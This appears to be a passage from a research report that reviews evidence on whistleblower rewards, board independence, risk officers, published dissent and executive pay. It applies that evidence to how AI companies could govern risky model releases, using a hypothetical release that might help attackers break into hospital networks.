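Rewards might also discourage people who report wrongdoing to win others' approval, because taking the money could make them look greedy. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) tested this in *Motivating Whistleblowers* with 471 participants in California. The participants formed firms of one manager and two employees, plus six members of the public. Each firm first did team tasks, meant to create some loyalty, in which members earned money from one another's correct answers. The manager could then double the firm's shared fund by breaking the law, which cost every member of the public a dollar.

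Employees had to say whether they would report a manager who did this. Reporting cost $2.50 and could not recover the public's money. In some sessions whistleblowers received a $5 reward. In some, members of the public could send them a smiling, neutral or frowning face. The researchers also varied whether the public knew that the lawbreaking cost them money. These are the shares of employees who would report:

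| | Public unaware of its loss | Public aware of its loss |
|---|---|---|
| No reward, no messages | 19% | 23% |
| Reward, no messages | 59% | 21% |
| Messages, no reward | 9% | 18% |
| Reward and messages | 40% | 57% |

Rewards raised reporting strongly in three of the four comparisons. The exception was the case in which the public knew about its loss but could not respond, and Butler and colleagues can only speculate about why. When the public didn't know it had lost money, the prospect of messages from the public lowered reporting by about 15 percentage points. When the public did know, messages raised reporting, but only when there was also a reward.

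For the Monday release, the reviewer would be in the left-hand column, because nobody has attacked a hospital yet and outsiders can't see what she is trying to prevent. The best condition in that column was a reward without public exposure, which is a reason to keep her name confidential. After an attack, recognition might encourage others to come forward.

The employees were also too pessimistic about the public. Even when people didn't know about their loss, more than 70 percent of those who judged a whistleblower sent a smiling face, and nobody sent a frowning face to one who had received a reward. If engineers overestimate how much their colleagues would resent them for whistleblowing, a company could correct this cheaply by publishing an anonymous staff survey.

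### Where payment and protection can go wrong

A field experiment found that paying people to report wrongdoing can make them less likely to do so. In *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin asked employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education to report confidentially on their colleagues' attendance. Among employees who had seen examples of the penalties an absent colleague might face, 15 percent reported absences when unpaid and 10 percent when paid. Fiorin attributes the fall to a moral aversion to earning money by harming others. When employees knew that their reports would have no consequences, payment raised reporting from 6 to 12 percent. *Environmental Governance and Whistleblower Rewards* (2025) also finds that rewards can discourage people from reporting, though the effect is weaker among those who care more about others' welfare.

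The results probably differ from those in California because the reports hurt different people. Butler's whistleblowers punished a manager they barely knew for taking money from strangers. In Fiorin's experiment, a report would have cost a fellow teacher or official part of their salary. An AI engineer's position is somewhere in between. Her report might delay a product without getting anyone dismissed, but it would also lower the value of her friends' shares. Being paid from a fine on the company would feel different to her from being paid for naming the colleague who wrote "mitigations in progress".

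Protecting whistleblowers also has side effects. *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection* (Wallmeier and Promann, 2025) reports an experiment in which 147 students in Hamburg played managers, employees and outsiders over repeated rounds. A manager could embezzle money from an outsider, and an employee could report it. The manager then decided whether to invest in the employee, who could repay the trust or keep the money. Immunity prevented the manager from taking money from an employee who had reported. Anonymity kept the manager from learning about the report until after the investment decision.

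| | No protection | Anonymity | Immunity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who would report embezzlement | 72% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Employees who would accuse an honest manager | 13% | 22% | 31% | 54% |
| Managers who embezzled | 41% | 32% | 24% | 8% |
| Managers who invested in the employee | 30% | 34% | 26% | 17% |

With both protections, embezzlement nearly disappeared, but false accusations became common and managers invested less. In this game, a false report protected participants' money as well as a true one did, so they had a clear reason to lie. SB 53 protects only employees with reasonable cause for their report, so the 54 percent figure probably overstates the danger under that law. The rounds with immunity always came after the rounds without it, so experience with the game could explain some of the change.

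The fall in trust may be the more serious warning for an AI developer. A safety team depends on engineers who volunteer awkward details about their own models. If those engineers begin to see every colleague as a possible informant, they could stop having the ordinary conversations that usually catch problems, even as formal reports increase.

### From a few euros to a career

Gillette and colleagues defend experiments with students by citing evidence that professionals behave much like them in market games, and that larger payments seldom change behavior dramatically. This defense is reasonable for their voting game but weaker for experiments on whistleblowing, because real whistleblowers can lose their careers, their friends and the means to pay a mortgage.

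In Schmolke and Utikal's experiment, the small reward was about 1.7 times the cost of reporting and the large one about 8.3 times. The reviewer who stands to lose $200,000 on her shares would need about $330,000 or $1.7 million to match those ratios. Under American securities law, whistleblowers receive at most 30 percent of the penalties collected. At that rate, SB 53's maximum penalty would bring her $300,000, a little less than the equivalent of the small reward, which led fewer than half of the people who had gained from the misconduct to report it. If she also expected to lose her job, the sum would be far too small. This comparison is only a rough guide, because nobody knows whether people respond to the ratio or the amount.

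Loyalty is just as hard to reproduce in the laboratory. Butler and colleagues' team tasks lasted only minutes, yet employees who had depended more on their teammates' answers were less likely to report. Years of working nights together, with a large payout in shares at the end, should make people even less likely to report.

Participants in most of the reporting experiments also knew for certain that someone had done wrong. The reviewer's main difficulty is that she has only an estimate of a danger, which may be wrong, and perhaps nobody has broken a rule. Most of the participants stated in advance what they would do if wrongdoing occurred, and in Butler's study only three of 103 firms ended with an actual report. The experiments are therefore better evidence of the direction of the effects than of their size, and reporting rates as high as 89 percent are a poor forecast for a real company.

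### How a board could invite objections

The most useful finding for a board is that disagreement has to exist before the meeting. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues recorded each member's choice privately before the group talked, and a board can do the same. On the Friday before the Monday release, every director could read the reviewer's own memo and send a provisional vote to the board's secretary, who would announce the count without names. A director who learned that two others also wanted to wait would know she had allies before she risked anything. The discussion could begin without the chief executive in the room.

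If the count were unanimous, the board could invite the reviewer to argue her own case and appoint a devil's advocate only if no real objector was available. The same evidence is a reason not to reserve one seat for "the safety director". Her colleagues might treat her objections as part of the job, as Nemeth's participants did with an assigned advocate. Two or three members whose objections were less predictable would be harder to discount.

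The experiments support ordering employees to report, offering them a reward that clearly exceeds what they stand to lose, and providing confidentiality at least until the harm becomes public. The reward should depend on whether an independent check finds the report well founded. If it depended on stopping the launch, employees would have a reason to exaggerate, and someone who accurately reported a danger too small to stop it would earn nothing.

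## Company and central bank data on independence and dissenting votes

Nobody assigns boards at random outside the laboratory, so each study of company accounts, board minutes or central bank transcripts is only as convincing as its method of dealing with this problem.

### Independent boards and profit

Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, had eleven independent directors on a board of fourteen. One company proves little. *The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (Bhagat and Black, 1998) was the first large, long-term study of whether big American companies with more independent boards perform better. It scored each board by subtracting the share of insiders from the share of independent directors, so a board of ten with seven independent directors, two executives and one retired executive, who counts as neither, scores 50 percent.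 Companies with higher scores did not perform better.

Bhagat and Black found that companies with low profits tend to make their boards more independent, so comparing companies with more and less independent boards could hide a real benefit of independence. They saw no sign that companies did better after making their boards more independent, but they could not observe how those companies would have done without the change.

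The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 offered a way around this problem. It required audit committees to consist entirely of independent directors, and the stock exchanges soon required a majority of independent directors on the whole board. Some companies already complied, while others had to change their boards regardless of how well they were doing. In *When are outside directors effective?*, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) used this difference to estimate the effect of the added directors. In a 2007 draft of the article, 36 percent of the companies did not yet meet the audit committee rule in 2000. Duchin and colleagues isolated the part of each board's change that this shortfall predicted, and checked whether profits, company value and share returns changed with it.

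Duchin and colleagues found that adding outside directors improved performance where they could easily learn about the company and worsened it where learning was hard. In the draft, the two effects roughly cancelled out on average, which may be why earlier studies found no effect. They judged learning to be hard if few stock analysts followed the company, if the analysts' earnings forecasts were far off, or if the forecasts differed widely.

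This design comes much closer to showing cause than a simple comparison, but it assumes that falling short of the rules in 2000 affected a company's later results only through its board. Sarbanes-Oxley also tightened the rules on accounting, auditing and disclosure, and those changes may have cost lax companies more.

For an AI developer, the finding supports giving outside directors good information before giving them more board seats. But how easily a company's earnings can be forecast is a poor guide to what its directors know about hazards. Dozens of analysts may follow a listed AI company closely enough to predict its revenue within a few percent, and none of them would know what the reviewer found in the hypothetical Monday release.

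A company can also satisfy an independence rule without changing much. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017) explains that some companies complied because the new definition reclassified their existing directors as independent. The post uses these companies as a placebo group, since only the label changed, and describes clean evidence on the average effect of requiring independent boards as limited and contested. *Friendly directors and the cost of regulatory compliance* (Wintoki and Xi, 2019) found that other companies replaced insiders with outside directors who had social ties. Exchange rules don't forbid such ties, so an old friend of the chief executive can qualify as independent.

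### Directors who cost their shareholders money

Profit is the wrong measure for a board that is supposed to protect the public at shareholders' expense. The financial crisis of 2007–2008 is a better test, because many banks then faced something close to a costly conflict between shareholders and the public. *Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis* (Erkens, Hung and Matos, 2012) covers 296 large financial companies in 30 countries. Companies with more independent boards in December 2006 had lower share returns up to September 2008. Having 10 percentage points more independent directors was associated with a return about 4 points lower, while the average company's shares lost 29 percent.

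One possible explanation for the link between board independence and poor returns was that independent directors had encouraged managers to take large risks before the crisis. Erkens and colleagues tested this using each company's estimated chance of default and the volatility of its share price, and found that neither was linked to board independence. Independent boards did, however, raise more money by selling new shares during the crisis. When they left out the 57 companies that sold shares, the link between independence and poor returns was no longer statistically significant.

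Selling shares at such a moment moves wealth from shareholders to lenders. Suppose a bank owes $100 billion and its assets will be worth either $120 billion or $80 billion, with equal chances. The lenders will get $90 billion on average and the shareholders $10 billion. If the bank raises another $10 billion in cash by selling shares, the lenders' average rises to $95 billion, because they would get back $90 billion in the bad case. The shares are then worth $15 billion in total. The new investors need $10 billion of that to break even, which leaves the old shareholders with $5 billion, half of what they had.

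The markets reacted in line with this reasoning. When companies announced share sales, their share prices fell by about 2 percent relative to the world market, and the cost of insuring their debt fell too. Companies that raised money were somewhat less likely to be delisted than others whose shares had done equally badly until then. Those that raised money did not perform better afterwards, possibly because government rescues also helped companies that had raised nothing.

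So the independent directors, on average, seem to have taken the decision that was costly for shareholders and safer for lenders, depositors and taxpayers. This is the most encouraging result for independence in the company data, though it is easy to overrate. Banks must hold a minimum of capital, and regulators step in when they fall below it. Banks that admitted losses early came closer to that minimum and had to raise new money. Companies with more independent boards still sold more shares after Erkens and colleagues allowed for each company's admitted losses, so the capital rules are probably not the whole explanation. But directors also had a selfish reason for caution, because a bank's failure ruins their reputations. In the Monday case, no regulator has set a minimum standard that the model fails, and a launch that went badly might never threaten the company.

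Because Erkens and colleagues measured boards before the crisis, the losses can't have caused the differences between them. They also compared companies within the same country and allowed for size, debt and type of business. They couldn't rule out that cautious companies prefer both independent directors and large capital buffers. They counted anyone who wasn't a full-time employee as independent, even a chief executive who had retired the month before, which is a much looser test than the stock exchange's.

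Companies with more of their shares held by investment and pension funds took more risk before the crisis and lost more during it. This gives some support to OpenAI's and Anthropic's decisions to keep most director elections out of investors' hands, whatever one thinks of the people who now hold that power.

### A risk officer with rank

Directors learn about most risks from managers, and in 2007 many managers did not know the risks themselves. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) opens with a remark by Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, that senior managers at some firms had not realized how exposed their firms were to risky mortgages. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore studied the employees whose job was to identify such risks. They read the annual filings from 1994 to 2009 of 72 of the largest American bank holding companies, the parent companies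 that own banks, which together held 78 percent of the banking system's assets. They combined six facts about each company into a Risk Management Index.

| Fact about the company in a given year | Average over all companies and years |
|---|---|
| It has a chief risk officer responsible for the whole company | 81% have one |
| The risk officer ranks as an executive | 40% |
| The risk officer is among the five best-paid executives | 21% |
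| The risk officer's pay, without shares and options, relative to the chief executive's total pay | 31% |
| At least one independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in finance | 31% |
| The risk committee meets more often than the average one | 44% |

Ellul and Yerramilli combined the six facts into one number using principal component analysis, a statistical method that sets the weights according to how the facts vary together from company to company. This meant they did not have to decide which fact matters most. Companies publish the pay of only their five best-paid executives, so if the risk officer was not among them, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed pay just below that of the fifth. This probably makes weak risk officers look stronger than they were, and so makes any benefit of strong ones harder to detect.

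They compared the index with tail risk, defined as a company's average share price loss on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year, or about thirteen days. Tail risk averaged 4.7 percent. Companies that scored high on the index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk during the crisis, fewer bad loans, and better profits and share returns. Over the whole period, a company's tail risk also tended to be lower the year after its index was higher. Comparing each company with itself removes the effect of lasting differences between companies, such as a tradition of prudence.

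It doesn't remove the effect of changes in a bank's attitude to risk. After a scare, a bank may cut its risks and promote its risk officer at the same time, and the promotion would then wrongly appear to have reduced the risk. Ellul and Yerramilli say the two explanations are very difficult to separate, but they concluded from further statistical tests that changes in attitude could not account for the entire result. They also considered that banks might appoint risk officers merely to satisfy supervisors, while the trading desks kept the real power. If all banks did this, the index should have had no relation to tail risk.

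They also found that banks that had the worst days during the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions over the following decade than other banks, which is a reason to doubt that a serious incident will by itself lead a careless AI company to reform. In years without a crisis, a high index had no relation to share returns, so an executive who holds shares sees no gain from strengthening the risk function until a disaster happens.

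The comparison is limited because tail risk is a loss to the bank's own shareholders, who have good reason to want it reduced, but an attack on hospitals with the help of an AI model would mainly harm patients. A chief risk officer at an AI company might be very good at preventing lawsuits and leaks and still not consider such attacks her responsibility, unless her job description included them.

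### What the minutes show

Most companies keep their board minutes secret. For *What Do Boards Really Do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach obtained the minutes of eleven companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. The summary by NBER, an American network of economists, reports nine companies, with 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings in 2007–2009.

Two-thirds of the issues before these boards concerned supervision of the managers, but the boards disagreed with the chief executive on only 3.3 percent of the issues they discussed. On 99 percent, they were given only one option. They asked for further information or an update on 8 percent of issues and took an initiative on about the same share. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach found that in 63 percent of meetings, the board did at least one of these things or did not vote in line with the chief executive.

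A disagreement rate of 3.3 percent doesn't prove that the boards were weak. A chief executive who expects a refusal may drop or change a proposal before the meeting, and the minutes would show only agreement. These boards also asked for more information, a gentler step than voting no, more than twice as often as they disagreed. Being given only one option is stronger evidence of weakness. If the board paper for a release offers only a launch, a director who wants two more months has to come up with that alternative, estimate its cost and find support for it within an hour. A board could require managers to present at least one costed delay for every major release.

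The sample is small, and a government with a large stake is an unusual shareholder. If anything, directors backed by a state owner might object more readily than others.

### What happens to directors who object

Studying which directors object requires votes recorded by name. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) uses such votes from China, where the public can see how individual independent directors of listed companies voted. It covers 2004 to 2012 and compares directors who sat on the same board and voted on the same proposals. If one director opposes a loan guarantee and a colleague approves it, the company and the guarantee are the same for both, so the difference must come from the directors.

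Directors with more of a career to protect, judged by their age and reputation, were more likely to dissent. Dissent later brought them more seats on other boards and a lower risk of punishment by regulators. It also improved governance, mainly because shareholders, lenders and regulators learned of the objection and reacted to it. In the models of silence, by contrast, a good reputation can depend on not making trouble.

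Other Chinese evidence points the opposite way. In *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?*, Du, Hou and colleagues (2018) found that the market reacted badly to companies whose independent directors publicly opposed major board decisions. They also found that these directors tended to lose directorships and received no reward in the long run. They suggest that companies may choose lenient directors because these leave managers in control.

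The within-board comparison is strong evidence about who objects. Both studies give weaker evidence about what happens afterwards, because directors did not object at random. Directors on a failing board have more to object to and may lose seats anyway, and an unusually able director may both object more and receive more offers. The market's reaction is a more immediate problem for an AI company's directors, many of whom own shares, because a public objection could lower the value of those shares on the day it appears.

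The threat of punishment for negligence also seems to affect how directors vote. *Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties*, a study in *Management Science*, found that Chinese independent directors became more likely to vote against management after regulators penalized someone in their network of fellow directors, and that the effect was long-lasting. Because someone else was penalized, the directors' own earlier votes can't explain the timing, although a scandal in their network might also have taught them what to look for. A Delaware company can exempt its directors from damages for carelessness, which removes much of the threat. Few American directors have seen a colleague penalized for allowing the release of a dangerous product.

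### What publication did to the Federal Reserve

Central banks provide a longer record of how committee members disagree. According to the University of Texas' *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates in the United States, disagree all the time but seldom vote against the chair, who has a uniquely powerful role. Many disagreements that seem to be about how much inflation to tolerate come from different beliefs about how many jobs would be lost by reducing it. Directors who share a mission could have similarly lasting disagreements about how likely an AI model is to help an attacker.

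Until 1993, members of the Fed's interest-rate committee did not expect outsiders to read a word-for-word record of their debates. That year, under pressure from Congress, the Fed agreed to publish the transcripts it had been keeping, after a five-year delay. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had told Congress that members use the meetings to try out new ideas, many of which they reject.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested whether members with reputations to protect disagree less when outsiders can read the record. Using a dataset they built from the Federal Open Market Committee's deliberations, they found that members became less inclined to disagree with the chair once the Federal Reserve began publishing transcripts. However, inflation was low in the later 1990s and Greenspan's standing was high, and either could have increased agreement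 even without published transcripts.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) tried to separate the effect of publishing the Federal Reserve's meeting transcripts from that of low inflation by comparing newcomers with veterans. Newcomers still have a reputation to make, so publication should affect them most, while low inflation should affect everyone about equally. The study used software that sorts text by topic to measure what each member talked about and how closely it resembled what the chair said. After publication began, newcomers prepared better and brought more data to the discussion of the economy, but in the discussion of interest rates they said less and sounded more like the chair, Alan Greenspan. In an article for the London School of Economics, Hansen and colleagues described the resulting debate as "better informed, though sterile".

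They then measured influence by checking whether other members took up the subjects a person had raised. On that measure, the benefit of better preparation outweighed the harm from conformity, which counts against the common view that publication simply ruins debate. But influence on the discussion doesn't show that the committee set better interest rates.

Publication changed how members spoke even though the transcripts came out five years later, when most of the decisions were in the past. An AI company therefore probably could not get its directors to speak freely just by promising to withhold transcripts for a few years.

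### Copying an independent agency

Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, proposes the Federal Reserve as a model for safety teams inside AI companies. The president can't dismiss the Fed's governors without cause, and they serve staggered fourteen-year terms. The Fed funds itself with interest on government securities, so it needs no yearly budget from Congress. Caputo contrasts this with OpenAI in 2024, where a Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous abilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided what to pass on to the company's leaders and board. The chief executive appointed the group's members, who rotated every year and had no protection from removal. The board relied for its information on people chosen by the executive it was supposed to check.

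Under his proposal, the board would have to ratify appointments to both bodies, and their members would be protected from removal. A separate fund that does not depend on the company's growth would pay for their work. Forty reviewers at $1 million a year each would cost $200 million over five years, less than one month's expected sales of the model in the Monday case. The fund would help with divided loyalties only if it paid in cash, since a reviewer with shares loses money from a delay even if her job is secure.

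Caputo accepts that such teams would slow the company down. He also notes that American courts have grown hostile to independent agencies because these limit the president's control of the executive branch. That objection doesn't apply to a company, which can restrict its own chief executive by contract. A stronger objection is that job security may not produce open dissent. Fed governors have about as much of it as anyone in public life, yet the committee still usually presents a united front. Job security removes the fear of dismissal, but not the wish to look competent or the deference to a powerful chair.

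The bank data are also slight evidence against his design. In Ellul and Yerramilli's index, risk officers counted as strong if they had the rank and pay of senior executives, which usually means they worked closely with the chief executive. An insulated safety team might be harder to silence but easier to leave out of the meeting where managers set the launch date. A company could try to combine insulation with access by giving its head of safety executive rank while leaving her appointment, pay and dismissal to the board. None of these studies tested that combination.

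Caputo's proposal leaves open how much of such a body's work the public should see. The Fed's experience with transcripts is a reason not to publish the discussion, because members need to be free to say something foolish or change their minds. It is a much weaker reason to keep votes secret, since the public could already see how Fed members voted before 1993. The Chinese data give the best reason to publish votes, because directors' objections had their effect through the outsiders who learned of them. The data can't show whether Chinese directors would have dissented more often in secret, since their votes were public throughout.

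Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, made a similar distinction in a 2014 review for the Bank of England. He recommended keeping the committee's early deliberations private and publishing a transcript of its decision meeting after a long delay. In *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes*, Ellen Meade, who later advised the Fed's board, told Hays that she expects Warsh to seek more open debate inside the Fed as well.

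OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has no duty to publish its decisions. Under this approach, it would publish a short notice after each major release. The notice could report, for example, that the committee approved the release by three votes to one, give the majority's reasons in a page, and include a paragraph by the dissenter, signed or not as she chose. Members would write their reasons before they met, which should bring some of the improvement in preparation that publication produced at the Fed.

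In the Monday case, publishing a notice at once might also tell attackers that the model is good at breaking into hospital networks. The committee could publish the vote immediately and withhold that part of its reasons until the company has fixed the problem. Someone other than the company's managers would have to decide when the problem is fixed, or the reasons might never be published.

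## Data on whistleblower rewards and long-term pay

Directors can only object to what they know about, and the people who know most are usually employees with a lot to lose. In laboratory experiments, volunteers risked a few euros or dollars by reporting a wrongdoer. Under American law, some employees who report real fraud have for decades received rewards, occasionally tens of millions of dollars, so economists can study people who risked their careers.

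### Who uncovers corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) collected 216 cases of alleged fraud at American companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits, dropped those that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, and read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first brought it to light. This was not always the person the press credited. For Enron, they name the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower.

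Employees uncovered 17 percent of the frauds, auditors 10 percent, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 7 percent, and shareholders 3 percent. Dyck and colleagues explain this by how easily each group can get information. Employees come across evidence of fraud in their normal work, whereas a regulator such as the SEC has to go looking for it.

In 10 of the 27 cases that an employee exposed, the employee stayed anonymous. Of the 17 whose names became known, about 14 said the company had fired them, pushed them out or greatly changed their responsibilities. Many said they would not speak up again. These employees had decided that reporting was worth it, so those who kept quiet may well have expected worse.

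The False Claims Act, a federal law against defrauding the government, lets a whistleblower who sues on the government's behalf collect 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. Health care employees can use the law more often than most because the government pays for so much health care. Employees uncovered 41 percent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Three whistleblowers in the sample received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

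Dyck and colleagues checked two other explanations for the gap. Employees might be more alert in any regulated industry, but regulated industries in general had no more employee whistleblowers than others. Health care companies might have fewer layers of management, so more people see what executives do. Flatter companies did have more employee whistleblowers, but the gap was about as large after allowing for this. The comparison still rests on 27 employee cases, only some of them in health care, and it can't include frauds that nobody uncovered.

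Dyck and colleagues also studied the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which gave employees of listed companies new protection against retaliation but no reward for reporting. They found no evidence that it led employees to expose more fraud, though their data end in 2004, which gave the law little time to work. The finding is still a reason for concern about California's SB 53, which protects some employees of AI developers but offers them no reward.

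### When a court raises the reward

Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so a better test would raise the reward and leave the industry alone. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, found such a test in the federal appeals courts, whose rulings bind only the lower courts in their own part of the country. Three rulings made suits under the False Claims Act more lucrative:

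- In 1994 the court for the western states ruled that the Justice Department could not block a settlement in a case it had not joined, which gave whistleblowers more room to bargain.
- In 2002 another court let whistleblowers recover more than the amount alleged in their first complaint.
- In 2007 a third court allowed penalties far larger than the government's losses.

Dey and colleagues studied 5,138 suits filed between 1994 and 2012, comparing the change in the affected courts with the change over the same period in the others. If suits rose from 100 to 115 in the affected courts and from 100 to 108 elsewhere, they would attribute the extra 7 to the ruling. Higher rewards led to 6.9 percent more suits. Filings in the unaffected courts did not fall, so whistleblowers hadn't simply taken their cases to friendlier judges.

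Dey and colleagues also conclude that the reports were better. The Justice Department investigated the average suit for 36.5 percent longer, and the share of suits it joined and the share that ended in a settlement each rose by about 3 percent. This is weaker evidence than the increase in the number of suits, because the 1994 ruling changed how settlements work. Dey and colleagues suggest that the ruling could have led the department to join more cases to police collusive deals. Some of the rise could therefore have happened without better reports.

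In the same study by Dey and colleagues, whistleblowers reported that companies fired more than a third of them and opened an internal investigation in only 6 percent of cases. Only 21 percent said they suffered no retaliation. But the lasting damage to their incomes looked moderate. Even ten years later, whistleblowers' incomes were $5,500 to $6,500 a year (7 to 9 percent) lower than those of people of the same gender and similar age who had held similar jobs at the same company. The average whistleblower could expect about $140,000 from a suit, enough to cover a loss of $6,500 a year for 21 years.

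That comparison probably makes the outcome look better than it was, because the income figure is the median for the neighborhood where the whistleblower lived. Someone who lost half her salary but stayed in her house would appear unharmed. The sum is also modest by the standards of an AI company. In the invented case of the Monday release, the reviewer stands to lose $200,000 on her shares before anyone retaliates against her.

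### Whether money brings false reports

Critics expect rewards to attract cranks, people with grudges and exaggerated claims. In the Hamburg experiment, employees given whistleblower protection did accuse honest managers fairly often. The SEC's programme is the largest real-world setting in which to look for these problems. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the SEC has had to pay people whose original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, and they receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected.

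The SEC paid more than $158 million to 65 whistleblowers in the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2026 (Smoak, 2026, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*). The table follows *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (National Law Review, 2026), whose adjusted column omits a few very large sums that other proceedings had already covered.

| Fiscal year | Tips received | Paid to whistleblowers | Sanctions and repayments ordered, adjusted |
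|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | about $600 million | $4.9 billion |
| 2024 | 24,000 | $255 million | about $3.6 billion |
| 2025 | 27,000 | about $60 million | about $2.7 billion |
| 2026 | 26,000 | about $158 million | $860 million |

The rise in tips is largely due to two people, who sent nearly 7,000 in 2023 and more than 14,000 in 2024 (Mondaq, *Top Takeaways From The Annual Report On The SEC's Whistleblower Program*). They sent about 12,000 in 2025 (SEC, *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026). The SEC can bar people who repeatedly make frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five in 2025, but sending a worthless tip takes almost no effort. AI will soon make it even easier, and lawyers for whistleblowers already attribute a surge of tips to it (Jarvis, *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*, 2026).

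A suit under the False Claims Act requires a court filing and usually a lawyer, which discourages weak claims. Even so, fewer than 30 percent of the suits in Dey and colleagues' data ended in a settlement, which they take as a sign that most lacked merit or good evidence. Larger rewards did not lower the share that settled, nor did they make whistleblowers less likely to raise the problem inside the company first, another common fear. Dyck and colleagues found a smaller share of frivolous suits in health care, where rewards are easiest to get, than elsewhere. The evidence from companies therefore gives little support to the claim that money makes the average report worse, though any programme needs people who can quickly discard useless reports.

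Rewards may also deter fraud. Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* describes research by Heemin Lee of Baruch College, who compared companies that were and were not covered by state laws offering whistleblower rewards. These laws reduced the probability of accounting fraud by about 7 percent, which is worthwhile but does not prevent most fraud.

### Why a share of the penalty fits AI safety poorly

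Both American programmes pay whistleblowers out of the money the government collects. If the reviewer reports that a model helps novices break into hospital networks, and no law forbids selling such a model, there is no penalty and so no reward. The sum also depends on how keen the government is to punish. The SEC brought 348 enforcement actions in 2026, the fewest since 1991, according to The Straits Times' *US SEC enforcement activity plunges two years into Trump administration* (2026). An employee who reports a violation now may wait years for a payment that depends on the next few administrations.

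A law that covered the danger might still pay whistleblowers nothing. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and the SEC pays rewards only when sanctions exceed $1 million. If California copied that threshold without raising its penalties, an engineer who proved one serious violation would receive no reward.

Rewards based on a share of the recovery also favor waiting. An engineer whose report stops a dangerous release prevents the harm that a prosecutor would point to, so there is no recovery to share. If the engineer waits until hospitals have been attacked, there is a case, and the engineer can receive a percentage of a large recovery. The SEC tries to limit this by reducing awards for unreasonable delay, as it did eight times in 2025, and by paying more to people who first used their company's internal channels. But neither adjustment helps someone whose early warning left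 nothing to prosecute.

Existing law gives whistleblowers two narrow routes. If an AI company told investors that it had followed its safety framework when it hadn't, an employee could report the false statement to the SEC. If it lied about a model's safety when selling it to a federal agency, a suit under the False Claims Act might succeed. Both routes require a lie to investors or a customer, however dangerous the model is. A company that warns investors frankly, as Anthropic did in its prospectus, makes the first route harder to use without reducing the risk to everyone else.

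A reward for warnings about AI would therefore need its own source of money. The SEC pays rewards from a fund financed by sanctions, which held about $319 million at the end of fiscal 2025. A levy on large developers could fill a similar fund, which would pay for warnings that independent experts judged well founded, whether or not anyone had broken a law. Lawmakers would have to decide who the experts were and how fast they must work, since a mistaken warning that held up the Monday release for a month would cost the company $300 million.

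### Pay that arrives later

Whistleblower rewards influence people who have already seen something wrong. Pay can influence executives' choices earlier, such as how much to spend on safety research or how soon to launch. The usual proposal is to tie more of their pay to results several years away. The effect of this is hard to test because companies that already plan for the long term may be the ones that choose it.

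*Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?* (Flammer and Bansal, 2017) compares shareholder proposals that narrowly passed with those that narrowly failed. The proposals asked American companies to give executives more long-term pay, such as shares they can't sell for some years. The study started from 808 proposals between 1997 and 2012 (The Wall Street Journal, 2016). A company where 50.4 percent vote yes is probably much like one where 49.6 percent do, and which side of the line a company falls on is close to chance. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity.

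Companies where a proposal narrowly passed became more valuable. Their share prices rose first. Profits dipped slightly at the start, then improved relative to assets and sales within about two years. The economist Alex Edmans, quoted in Ivey Business School's *Looking ahead Ivey researchers show the value of long term orientation*, takes the dip as a sign that thinking long-term means giving something up in the short term. The companies also invested more in innovation and in relations with groups such as employees and customers. Such votes usually only advise the board, so some companies may have ignored them, and changing executives' pay could have a larger effect than the one measured.

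The result applies to companies where the vote was close. At Anthropic, the founders' special share carries 50.1 percent of general votes, so no proposal can pass without them and there may never be a close vote to learn from. The study also measured benefits that eventually reached shareholders, so it doesn't cover a two-month delay that protects hospitals but never earns the money back. Long-term pay rewards such a delay only if skipping it would hurt the company before the executive can sell their shares.

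### Cuts in the quarter when shares vest

The opposite test is to see what executives do when they are about to be able to sell their stock. Shares and options vest when the recipient gains the right to keep them and, usually, to cash them in, so a chief executive with a lot of stock vesting in March has a reason to want a high share price that month. Simply comparing investment with the amount of stock vesting would mislead if boards let stock vest when a company had few good projects left, because investment would then fall anyway.

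Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2012) avoided this in *Equity Vesting and Investment* by using vesting dates that boards had set several years earlier, when they granted the stock. A board that made a grant in 2004 could hardly have known which projects would look attractive in the spring of 2008. Edmans and colleagues asked whether investment changed in the quarters when more stock happened to vest.

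When the amount of a chief executive's stock vesting in a quarter was higher by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), the growth of spending on research and equipment fell by an amount equal to 0.2 percent of the company's assets a year, or $20 million at a company with $10 billion in assets. The drop equals 11 percent of the average rate of investment. In the same quarters, companies issued more optimistic earnings guidance and analysts raised their forecasts. The average chief executive sold only about $140,000 more in shares, according to the magazine CFO.

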